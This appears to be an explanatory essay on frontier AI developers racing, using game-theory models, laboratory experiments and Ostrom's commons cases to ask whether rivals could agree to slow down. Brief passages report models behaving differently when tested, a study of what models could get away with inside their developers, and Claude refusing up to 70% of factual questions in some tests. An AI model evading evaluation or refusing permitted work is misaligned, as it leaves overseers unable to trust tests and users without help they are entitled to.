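| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if that capability is low. When every team knows every capability, the leader cuts its safety until the second-place team has no reason to cut further. The leader's safety then equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%.

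However, full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability if both enmity and μ are low. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, for example, the probability of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

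The result about knowledge need not contradict Ostrom's finding that monitoring supports cooperation. The teams choose their level of safety once and have no agreement to enforce, so they can't use what they learn to detect a breach or respond to it. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can interfere with trust and make agreements harder to reach.

Two models from 2026 still assume a single race but explain in more detail why companies run it so fast. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed. When the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

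*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Developers have reason to hurry because arriving early improves their odds of winning a commercial prize, and because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The common rule in Gan's comparison sets the same share for every developer, at the level that maximizes their joint payoff.

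| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

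These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the contest so that three developers would race at that speed. Comparing the rows is more informative than reading any one of them alone. The danger depends a good deal on how much a head start helps. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. If it multiplied them by only about 1.6, the probability of catastrophe with three developers would fall from 75% to 49%.

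Removing the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but that figure overstates the prize's separate importance. If each developer first had to count the whole danger from its own research, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 33%, and removing the prize would then close only 39% of the original gap. The prize and the neglect of some of the danger each speed up development much less alone than together.

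Gan also considered developers that publish every capability finding immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and in Gan's model they slow to the coordinated pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams become more reckless when they merely know who is ahead. Publication would work less well in practice than in Gan's model, because companies can delay it or keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

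In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to follow the common rule fails because each developer would gain by speeding up again. But each developer picks one research share for the entire race, so its rivals have no chance to detect cheating and retaliate. The model therefore cannot show whether repeated dealings would lead developers to keep the promise.

### Races in which rivals can respond

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but called an enforceable agreement "very hard". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) started from these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and asked why companies that would all like to stop might not.

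In their model, two firms advance their technology until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. A disaster would wipe out both firms' profits, and the risk of one continues until both have stopped. Once the danger outweighs the extra profit from going further, each firm would rather stop if the other does.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race ends after a limited distance. A firm that stops at the right point knows that its rival will notice and stop too, because the rival no longer has to fear a competitor that is still racing. If detection is slow, the firm that stops first loses ground for a long time while the danger continues. Each firm can then keep racing because the other does, and if they never stop, disaster is certain. Faster detection rules out endless racing, but it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so both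 still go somewhat too far.

A permanent stop is an extreme form of restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models something closer to pacing, in which two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm can advance its capability. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level of safety knowledge, but above that level both firms face a constant or rising risk of a disaster that ends all their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

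The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh called the effective hazard, a measure of the danger from racing. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing cannot hold, because both firms do better by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can hold however slowly the firms detect defection, because racing ahead is too dangerous to be worth the profit. Between those values, the firms can sustain either racing or pacing, and the threat of a future race can keep them pacing if they would detect a defection soon enough.

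Unlike the simple condition, this model lets a defector keep the lead it built in secret. If the lag is L, that lead is L(1 − g) by the time the rival responds, and the rival cannot close it because neither firm can exceed the maximum speed. Restraint can still hold if the lag is short. One of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. With those values and a constant hazard above the safe level, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. By their formula, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable lag about seven times as long, increasing it from about 0.09 to 0.61 units of time.

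So a firm's fear for its own future can partly make up for slow detection, but only if the firm believes in the danger. That belief is also the first trait on Ostrom's list of what leads users to adopt rules. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside a company, could speed up detection by revealing progress before release. The firms in their model already know what level is safe and how quickly the danger grows beyond it, whereas AI developers disagree about both.

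### Experiments with a loss that nobody can undo

Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, tested whether people hold back when overuse could destroy a shared resource for good. They used a repeated laboratory game in which the participants' own use of the resource could destroy it and end the game.

Walker and Gardner compared the participants' choices with the game's equilibria, the patterns of play in which nobody gains by changing plans alone. Where the equilibrium carried a significant risk of destruction, every group destroyed the resource, most of them quickly. In another version, the game also had a completely safe equilibrium with close to the best possible earnings, but the participants did not settle on it. This is discouraging for the middle range in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where both pacing and racing are possible. Even when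 a safe outcome would benefit everyone, the members may not reach it without a reliable way to coordinate.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied a danger that begins at a threshold. In experiments of this kind, members of a group spend their own money to cut imaginary emissions, and if the group does too little, all of them suffer a large loss. When participants knew where the threshold was, they were almost certain to avoid crossing it. Cooperation collapsed when they were uncertain where it was, though uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

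A small calculation shows why. Suppose each unit of restraint reduces a member's payoff by 1, and crossing the threshold reduces every member's payoff by 15. If the threshold is known and the group has shown just enough restraint to avoid crossing it, a member who withholds one unit gains 1 and loses 15. But if the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of 100 levels, withholding one unit raises the chance of crossing it by only 1 percentage point. The expected loss is 0.15, so the member does better by cheating. With only ten possible levels, the expected loss is 1.5, so restraint is again the better choice.

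Barrett and Dannenberg later confirmed that the amount of uncertainty matters. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, they predicted that groups can overcome uncertainty below a certain level but not above it, and behaviour in the laboratory changed sharply around that level. Groups still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual damage, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which discusses several such experiments.

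AI developers probably face too much uncertainty to cooperate easily, since nobody knows which level of capability would be disastrous. Each can reason that its next model is unlikely to cause a disaster, and each may be right, while the combined risk keeps growing. Better tests for dangerous capabilities would help each company make its own models safer. If the climate results carry over to AI, these tests could also make an agreement among rivals easier to keep by narrowing the range in which the threshold might lie.

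Neither experiment involved a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran one with 338 people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. An unsafe choice also increased that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

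Fernández Domingos and Han expected more safe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference, and the players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also made unsafe choices more common.

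The response to the opponent's last move resembles the retaliation that sustains restraint in a repeated game, but it can sustain a race just as well, because one early unsafe choice can lead to another. In the experiment, any setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the results don't show whether people would be more careful if an opponent's recklessness could ruin them too.

### A series of releases or a decisive finish

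AI development has so far looked more like a continuing contest than a single race. Companies release one model after another, and at the end of 2026 three were still close together at the front. Askell and colleagues called this a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and never reach a finish line. They also pointed out that being first is not always an advantage, because later companies can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. A developer that expects many more releases has a reason to protect its relations with the others.

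They warned, though, that if progress became extremely fast, the situation might be closer to a single encounter, because one company could gain a very large advantage before its rivals or any regulator had time to react. The most likely cause of such fast progress is AI that does much of the work of building its own successors. A lead in capability would then speed up the leader's research and widen the lead.

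Several developers and their staff spoke in 2026 as if this point might be near. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic warned on 4 June that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. The company disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and it called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the acceleration he expected to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Writing code is only part of AI research, so Anthropic's figure does not show that models can replace the people who decide what to build. Still, these warnings come from people who can see unreleased systems, and they imply that the usual interval between models may shrink.

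A shorter interval makes a given detection lag more damaging. In Gan's scenario of an 18-month race, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Those last three months also carry three-quarters of the danger. If rivals needed four months to discover a secret training run, they could respond in time during most of the race, but a developer that defected at the start of the last three months would finish before they noticed.

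Under the simple repeated-game condition, restraint is also harder to sustain if the contest might end at any time. With δ = 0.9 and a lag of one period, three developers sharing the prize equally can sustain restraint as long as the chance that the contest ends in any period is at most about 26%. For two developers, the limit is about 44%. A company that thinks the end is near, even mistakenly, has a stronger reason to defect, and rivals that suspect this have a reason to defect first.

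Developers could weaken that motive by agreeing in advance to share what the winner gains. If a defector among three developers could keep only three-quarters of the prize, the longest tolerable lag would rise from three periods to five, assuming δ = 0.9 and no risk of the contest ending. OpenAI made a related promise in 2018, which Askell and colleagues quoted. If a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The promise would reduce the pressure of a close finish, but OpenAI would have to keep it when breaking it was most tempting, and its rivals might have no later round in which to retaliate.

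## Who belongs to the group, and how fast newcomers arrive

The models of repeated dealings assume a fixed number of developers, but a company that never joined a pact can also make it fail. If three developers agree to slow down and a fourth keeps going, the fourth gains customers and time, and the three have no agreement with it to enforce.

Clear boundaries come first among Ostrom's design principles because, when outsiders can use a resource freely, members who invest in it may lose the return to people who contributed nothing. At worst, the outsiders destroy the resource. Ostrom added that heavy demand from potential newcomers can make members place almost no value on the future, so that each does best by taking as much as possible now. She considered a boundary only a first step, because the members of a closed group can still ruin the resource themselves. Similarly, three AI developers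 with no possible challenger could race one another as hard as they would with challengers.

### Two fisheries that could not keep newcomers out

About 300 fishers lived in Mawelle, a village at the southern tip of Sri Lanka. Most fished with beach seines, which are nets half a mile long. Each net took at least eight men to haul in and cost about three times a household's yearly income. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, so the owners followed a strict sequence that gave each net a turn at the best spot at dawn. Paul Alexander, whose research Ostrom used, spent two years there and never saw a dispute about the order.

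The sequence shared out turns but did not limit the number of nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets, a man with one share received 1/160 of the annual catch. If his two sons split that share, each received 1/320, but if one of them helped build a twenty-first net, each received 1/168. The new net made both sons better off but reduced every other share from 1/160 to 1/168 of the catch.

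A 1933 law capped the nets at the 32 then in use, but officials did not enforce it. A new road and an ice factory then opened the market for fresh fish, prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941, and by 1945 the village had 71 nets. A petition in 1946 led to a new limit of 77, which slowed growth for almost two decades. In 1964 David Mahattea, a newcomer to beach-seining, asked his member of parliament for permission to add more nets. A rival faction leader soon did the same through the opposition party, and together they added 24 nets, bringing the total to 108.

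The other fishers tried to shut out the new nets by restarting the sequence just before the new nets' turn. In 1966 this led to a brawl at sea, and armed police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets could be used. By 1971 an owner with a single share fished in the rich season only about once every three years.

The fishers knew that extra nets would hurt them, and they had a good rule for sharing the beach, but they lacked the authority to close it to newcomers. Much of the early pressure to let more people in came from members' own sons, and the officials who could have kept newcomers out stood to gain votes, and perhaps bribes, by admitting them.

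The inshore fishery at Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, did well until the 1970s, when the government encouraged some local fishers to build trawlers and rarely enforced a rule requiring trawlers to stay three miles offshore. The first trawlers made good money, so others followed, until the fleet as a whole spent more than it earned. The total catch stayed about the same, but the catch per unit of effort fell sharply. A cooperative tried to mediate but had disappeared by 1983. By then six groups, including charter boats and spear-fishermen, were competing for the same fish.

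Ostrom blamed Bodrum's failure partly on entry, but also on the number of fishers, about 400, and on the fact that any limit would have favoured one kind of boat over another. AI newcomers can cause a similar difficulty when their business differs from the incumbents'. For instance, a company that publishes its models for anyone to download has little use for a rule written for companies that sell access to theirs.

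### Counting the frontier developers

In Törbel, the members decided whom to admit, so everyone knew who belonged. Nobody admits companies to the AI frontier, and the number of frontier developers depends on how one counts them.

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) described the frontier as largely a contest among three companies, and also named four other American companies and 15 Chinese ones that build their own models.

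If capability scores define the group, its size depends on the cut-off chosen. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index, on which OpenAI's best model scored 159 in spring 2026. Three other companies had a model within five points of it, and six had one within ten. Both counts are minimums, since Epoch AI may not have scored every company's newest model. The margins of error are also wide. The plausible range was 156 to 167 for OpenAI's model and 148 to 159 for the best model from Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, so the two overlapped.

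Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which developers to regulate. California's frontier-AI law of 2025 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate which models exceed these thresholds. Epoch AI estimated 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5, but labelled both figures speculative.

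A company can also become a member by signing an agreement. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) listed the leaders of six companies who signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026.

| Measure | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Contest for the top, November 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
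| Within 5 points of the top score, spring 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | at least 4 |
| Within 10 points of the top score, spring 2026 | The same four, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai | at least 7 |
| Estimated training compute above 10^25 | Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | at least 4 |
| Probably subject to the heavier duties in California | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | about 5 |
| Signed the White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 6 |
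| All the model makers Gul named | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, xAI; Alibaba, Baichuan, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, iFlytek, Meituan, MiniMax, Moonshot, SenseTime, StepFun, Tencent, Xiaomi, Z.ai | 22 |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would belong to the group by almost any standard. (Google is missing from the compute row only because Epoch AI gives no estimate for its recent models.) It is harder to decide who else belongs. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Moonshot model ranked fourth on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model. Moonshot did not sign the accord, while Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, did.

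Compute thresholds can also miss companies that train capable models with relatively little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of the computing power at which California's law applies.

### How long newcomers take

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023. Two years later, its Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index, level with OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier. DeepSeek also dates from 2023, when a Chinese hedge fund turned a side project into a company. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek's V3 model roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about a year and a half after the company was founded and seven months after GPT-4o came out.

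Meta had built models for years before it reorganized its AI work in mid-2025 and hired heavily from its rivals. Its first model after the change, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 and scored within about a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out a month earlier. So a rich company that already had the hardware needed about nine months to return to the leading group.

Other newcomers started in businesses less related to AI. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, released its first models in 2025. Gul reported that within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Traffic is a weak guide to capability, though, because customers also choose a model for its price.

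A company that starts from nothing might therefore arrive too late to matter in a short race, such as Gan's illustrative one, which lasted only 18 months. The more pressing threat to a pact comes from companies already close behind. Several organizations have estimated how far behind they are, usually by looking at how old the leading models were when a follower matched them.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates for models whose trained parameters anyone can download, and Epoch AI also compares Chinese models with American ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI (2026), its British counterpart AISI (2026) and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses the Artificial Analysis index, give separate estimates for GLM-5.2.

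| Source | Models that trail | Abilities | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models | Overall | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models | Overall | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models | Overall | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | about 8 |
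| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | about 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 3.4 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI, whose tests included private ones, found a lag four times as long. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier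 models at cyber tasks.

Observers also disagree about whether the gap is widening. CAISI's data show American models pulling further ahead of Chinese ones, whereas the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap. The Decoder, which reported the discrepancy, suspected CAISI of a political agenda. That is possible for a government body, but CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and private tests are harder to prepare for. A reasonable working estimate is that the best followers lag by four to eight months.

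### What lowers the barrier and what raises it

Followers have an easier task than leaders because they know what works. DeepSeek and other companies publish detailed accounts of their methods, and an open-weight model gives a newcomer a finished system to build on. Followers can also learn from closed models through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. Leaders try to prevent this, with mixed success. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

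People also take knowledge with them when they leave a developer. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and so did Mira Murati, who started Thinking Machines in early 2025. Tunguz (2026) noted that her company had released a large open-weight model by July 2026. Like the sons in Mawelle, these entrants came from inside the group, so a rule against outsiders would not have stopped them.

The computing power needed for a given level of capability also falls quickly. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Grok 4 had six months before, with about one eighty-sixth of the training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. That ratio probably overstates the reduction, because the figure for Grok 4 is speculative and xAI may have used more compute than it needed. GPT-5 scored two points higher than Kimi K2.5 and used about 11 times as much compute, which is still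 a large difference in compute for models released less than six months apart.

Reaching the frontier has become more expensive. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and notes that computing power on that scale is increasingly scarce. Data centres also need large supplies of electricity, which a newcomer may wait years to obtain.

The leaders can also hold back their best work. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, a system announced in May 2026, as unreleased. Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot access, and the lags in the table compare only public models. The leaders' true lead may therefore be longer than four to eight months, although followers may have unreleased models too.

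These barriers protect the members of a pact, but they also let a few companies decide who may work at the frontier. Konwinski objects to this and wants a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power to compete. More entry would spread power and might bring in more safety researchers, but a pact would then need restraint from more organizations.

### Chips as a boundary

One reply is that the supply of chips already limits who can join the group. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. A few cloud and AI companies own most of the chips. If these makers and owners refused to supply anyone outside an agreement, newcomers could not train a frontier model. Chips are also easy to count.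 Törbel's rule similarly controlled grazing through each family's supply of winter hay.

Some evidence suggests that restricting chips slows followers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, named American export controls among the reasons Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. But DW (2026) reported that Chinese companies, without the best chips, turned to dozens of open-source models built on "good enough" technology. Anyone can download such models, so the restrictions may also have encouraged these companies to spread their technology.

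Limits on chips don't keep every newcomer out. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter. Its popularity shows that a company can train a competitive product without Nvidia, though not that the model could match the best American ones. Falling compute requirements weaken the limits further. If a given capability needs a tenth as many chips after half a year, a limit that keeps newcomers from reaching it today will soon stop doing so.

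The gatekeepers' motives are a separate problem. Nvidia earns money from every new company that buys its chips, much as Mawelle's officials gained from every net they registered. Cloud companies earn rent from newcomers, and several also build models, so they could use a safety rule to deny a competitor computing power. Chip makers and chip owners have little reason to limit entry voluntarily, but they might do it if governments required it and checked that they did.

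Even an imperfect barrier to newcomers could help developers that want to slow down for a year or two, because it would lengthen their lead. But it would do little about companies that already own many chips, including any member that leaves the pact.

### New arrivals and later spread

A newcomer may overtake the members while they are holding back, or it may reproduce, months later, something they have already built. A pact to slow the frontier might survive the arrival of a follower, because the follower's model is no more capable than systems the members have already studied. The pact would probably not survive an outsider taking the lead, because the members' restraint would no longer limit how fast the most dangerous systems advance, and every member would have a reason to start racing again.

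How long members could hold back before an outsider passed them depends on the size of their lead and on how much outsiders rely on copying them. If members are ahead by G months of progress at their old speed, and they slow to a fraction r of that speed while outsiders move at a fraction f of it, the lead lasts G/(f − r) months. For example, if members slow to half speed and outsiders keep up the members' old speed (f = 1), a four-month lead lasts eight months and an eight-month lead lasts 16. If outsiders slow to three-quarters of that speed because they have fewer new methods and answers to copy, the same leads last 16 and 32 months. If outsiders can only follow, they slow to the members' speed (f = r) and never catch up.

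According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American, and China has never been less than four months behind. This could mean that Chinese companies depend on American work, but it could equally mean that they are independent and have fewer chips. In the second case, they would keep going if the American companies slowed down.

Whether followers can lead matters for the plan that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in September 2026. Under the plan, as summarized in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. The companies' agreement would leave out most of their closest followers. If those followers can lead, and the companies slow to half speed, the governments have perhaps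 eight to 16 months to bring those states in.

Later spread puts a different kind of pressure on members by eroding what they earn from models they have already released. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. A developer that pauses keeps its lead in capability for a while, but competitors keep releasing cheaper copies of its current products, and developers usually escape that competition by releasing a new model.

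Some restraint is also meant to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, and it fails if that ability later spreads. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that, as of August 2026, a voluntary White House review of frontier models for cyber risk left out open-source models. Earlier research by Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less, and at that point control over advanced chips no longer helps.

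For abilities like these, an agreement to withhold a model gives others time to prepare. If the lag is six months, software companies have about six months to find and repair the weaknesses that the model could exploit. That may be enough time to repair a browser. The delay would not help against an ability for which there is no defence. The best followers also now catch up in much less than the two years that Yudkowsky allowed.

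## What rival developers can see of each other's work

In the simplest model of repeated dealings, members keep restraining themselves only if they can discover a defection soon enough. Such models usually assume that everyone knows what the others did in the last round. Ostrom objected that in a real commons, someone has to make the effort to find out. In her long-lasting cases people did make that effort, often because their own rules made monitoring easy.

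### Canals and fishing spots

Many irrigators take water in turns. A farmer near the end of his turn would like a little more time, and the next farmer would like to start early. Both are at the canal when the turn changes, so the next farmer would see the first run over, and the first can prevent an early start, without either making a special effort to watch the other.

The fishers of Alanya arrived at a similar arrangement. About 100 of them worked the inshore waters in small boats, and in the early 1970s they competed, sometimes violently, for the best spots. They eventually settled on rules under which licensed fishers draw lots each September for named fishing sites. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, then one site west every day until May, which gives everyone an equal chance at the migrating fish.

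A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early, so anyone who sneaks in will meet the person with the most to lose. The other fishers will back that person because they want the same protection when they have a good site. The fishers have settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse. Ostrom doubted that government officials could have designed such a system without fishing there for a long time themselves.

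Some groups also appointed guards and gave them reasons to do the job well. In Japanese villages, guards kept the sake they collected from offenders. Users could easily dismiss a guard who slacked off, and they watched the guards as well as one another. Watching also benefited the watcher himself, since a farmer who looked for cheats and found none knew he was not a fool to follow the rules.

People watched each other more closely when cheating could do more harm. During the depression of the 1930s, villagers in Yamanaka, Japan, ignored a good deal of illegal woodcutting because they expected it to be temporary and thought the forest could withstand it. In the village of Shiwa, during a severe drought, a single broken dike could do great damage, and the guards were as tempted as anyone to steal water. All the adult men therefore patrolled the dikes every night until the emergency ended. If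 one reckless training run could cause a disaster, AI developers, like the villagers of Shiwa, can't safely overlook a few violations.

### From research to release

AI developers have a strong motive to monitor each other, but they are not in a position to see much of each other's work. The table shows what outsiders can usually observe at each stage, from a model's first experiments to its release.

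| Stage | Rival developer | Outside evaluator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Published papers, job moves, rumours | Plans and results, if the developer shows them | Little more than a rival |
| Training run | New data centres and chip purchases | Methods and records, if the developer shows them | In the EU, notice of runs above 10^25 operations |
| Internal use | Almost nothing | Logs and staff, by invitation | In California, summaries of the developer's own risk assessments |
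| Testing | Nothing until the developer publishes results | The model itself, by invitation | The model itself, under voluntary agreements |
| Release | The model's answers, speed and price | The same | The same |

Developers keep their research methods as trade secrets, because a company that describes a better way to train models lets every competitor use it. A training run is harder to hide completely. Large data centres show up in satellite images, and outsiders can estimate how many chips they hold. But the same chips can train a new model, run small experiments or answer customers' questions, and these uses look much alike from outside. Rivals can therefore use a chip count to estimate the largest training run a developer could carry out, but not to tell whether one is under way.

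Internal use is the hardest stage to observe. A company can use an unreleased model for its own research for months without giving any customer or competitor access. Some companies have let outsiders study this stage. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to study what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them.

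Once a company releases a model, its rivals can test it the same day, but they see only what the company chose to sell. They can't tell how long it held the model back, which tests it skipped or what it has kept for itself. Models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and may behave differently, which limits what evaluators and governments can learn from testing as much as it limits rivals.

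Governments can see somewhat more before release. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). That August the White House and the leading companies discussed a framework for vetting models, but the White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). An official who tests a model in private may learn that its developer has been careful, but other developers learn this only if the official can tell them. Private testing therefore does little to reassure them that holding back is safe.

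### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people used their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

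The fall in the average score exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several old ones stricter and scored some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, for the first time. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers. But IBM does not compete to build the most capable model, so it probably has less to lose by being open.

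Developers now disclose some of the missing information privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a shift toward private disclosure in both voluntary commitments and recent laws. Partnership on AI objects that it can't earn the public's trust. A pact among developers could work with private disclosure if the information reached the other members, but most of it goes to governments and chosen evaluators.

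### Tests, reports and insiders

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to monitoring each other the way irrigators do. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than it had expected to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, so they made fewer errors but were less useful.

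The exercise showed that direct competitors can examine each other's products and publish unflattering findings. The models were already public, so the tests could reveal weak safeguards but not a secret training run. The access also depended on goodwill. Around the same time, Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing.

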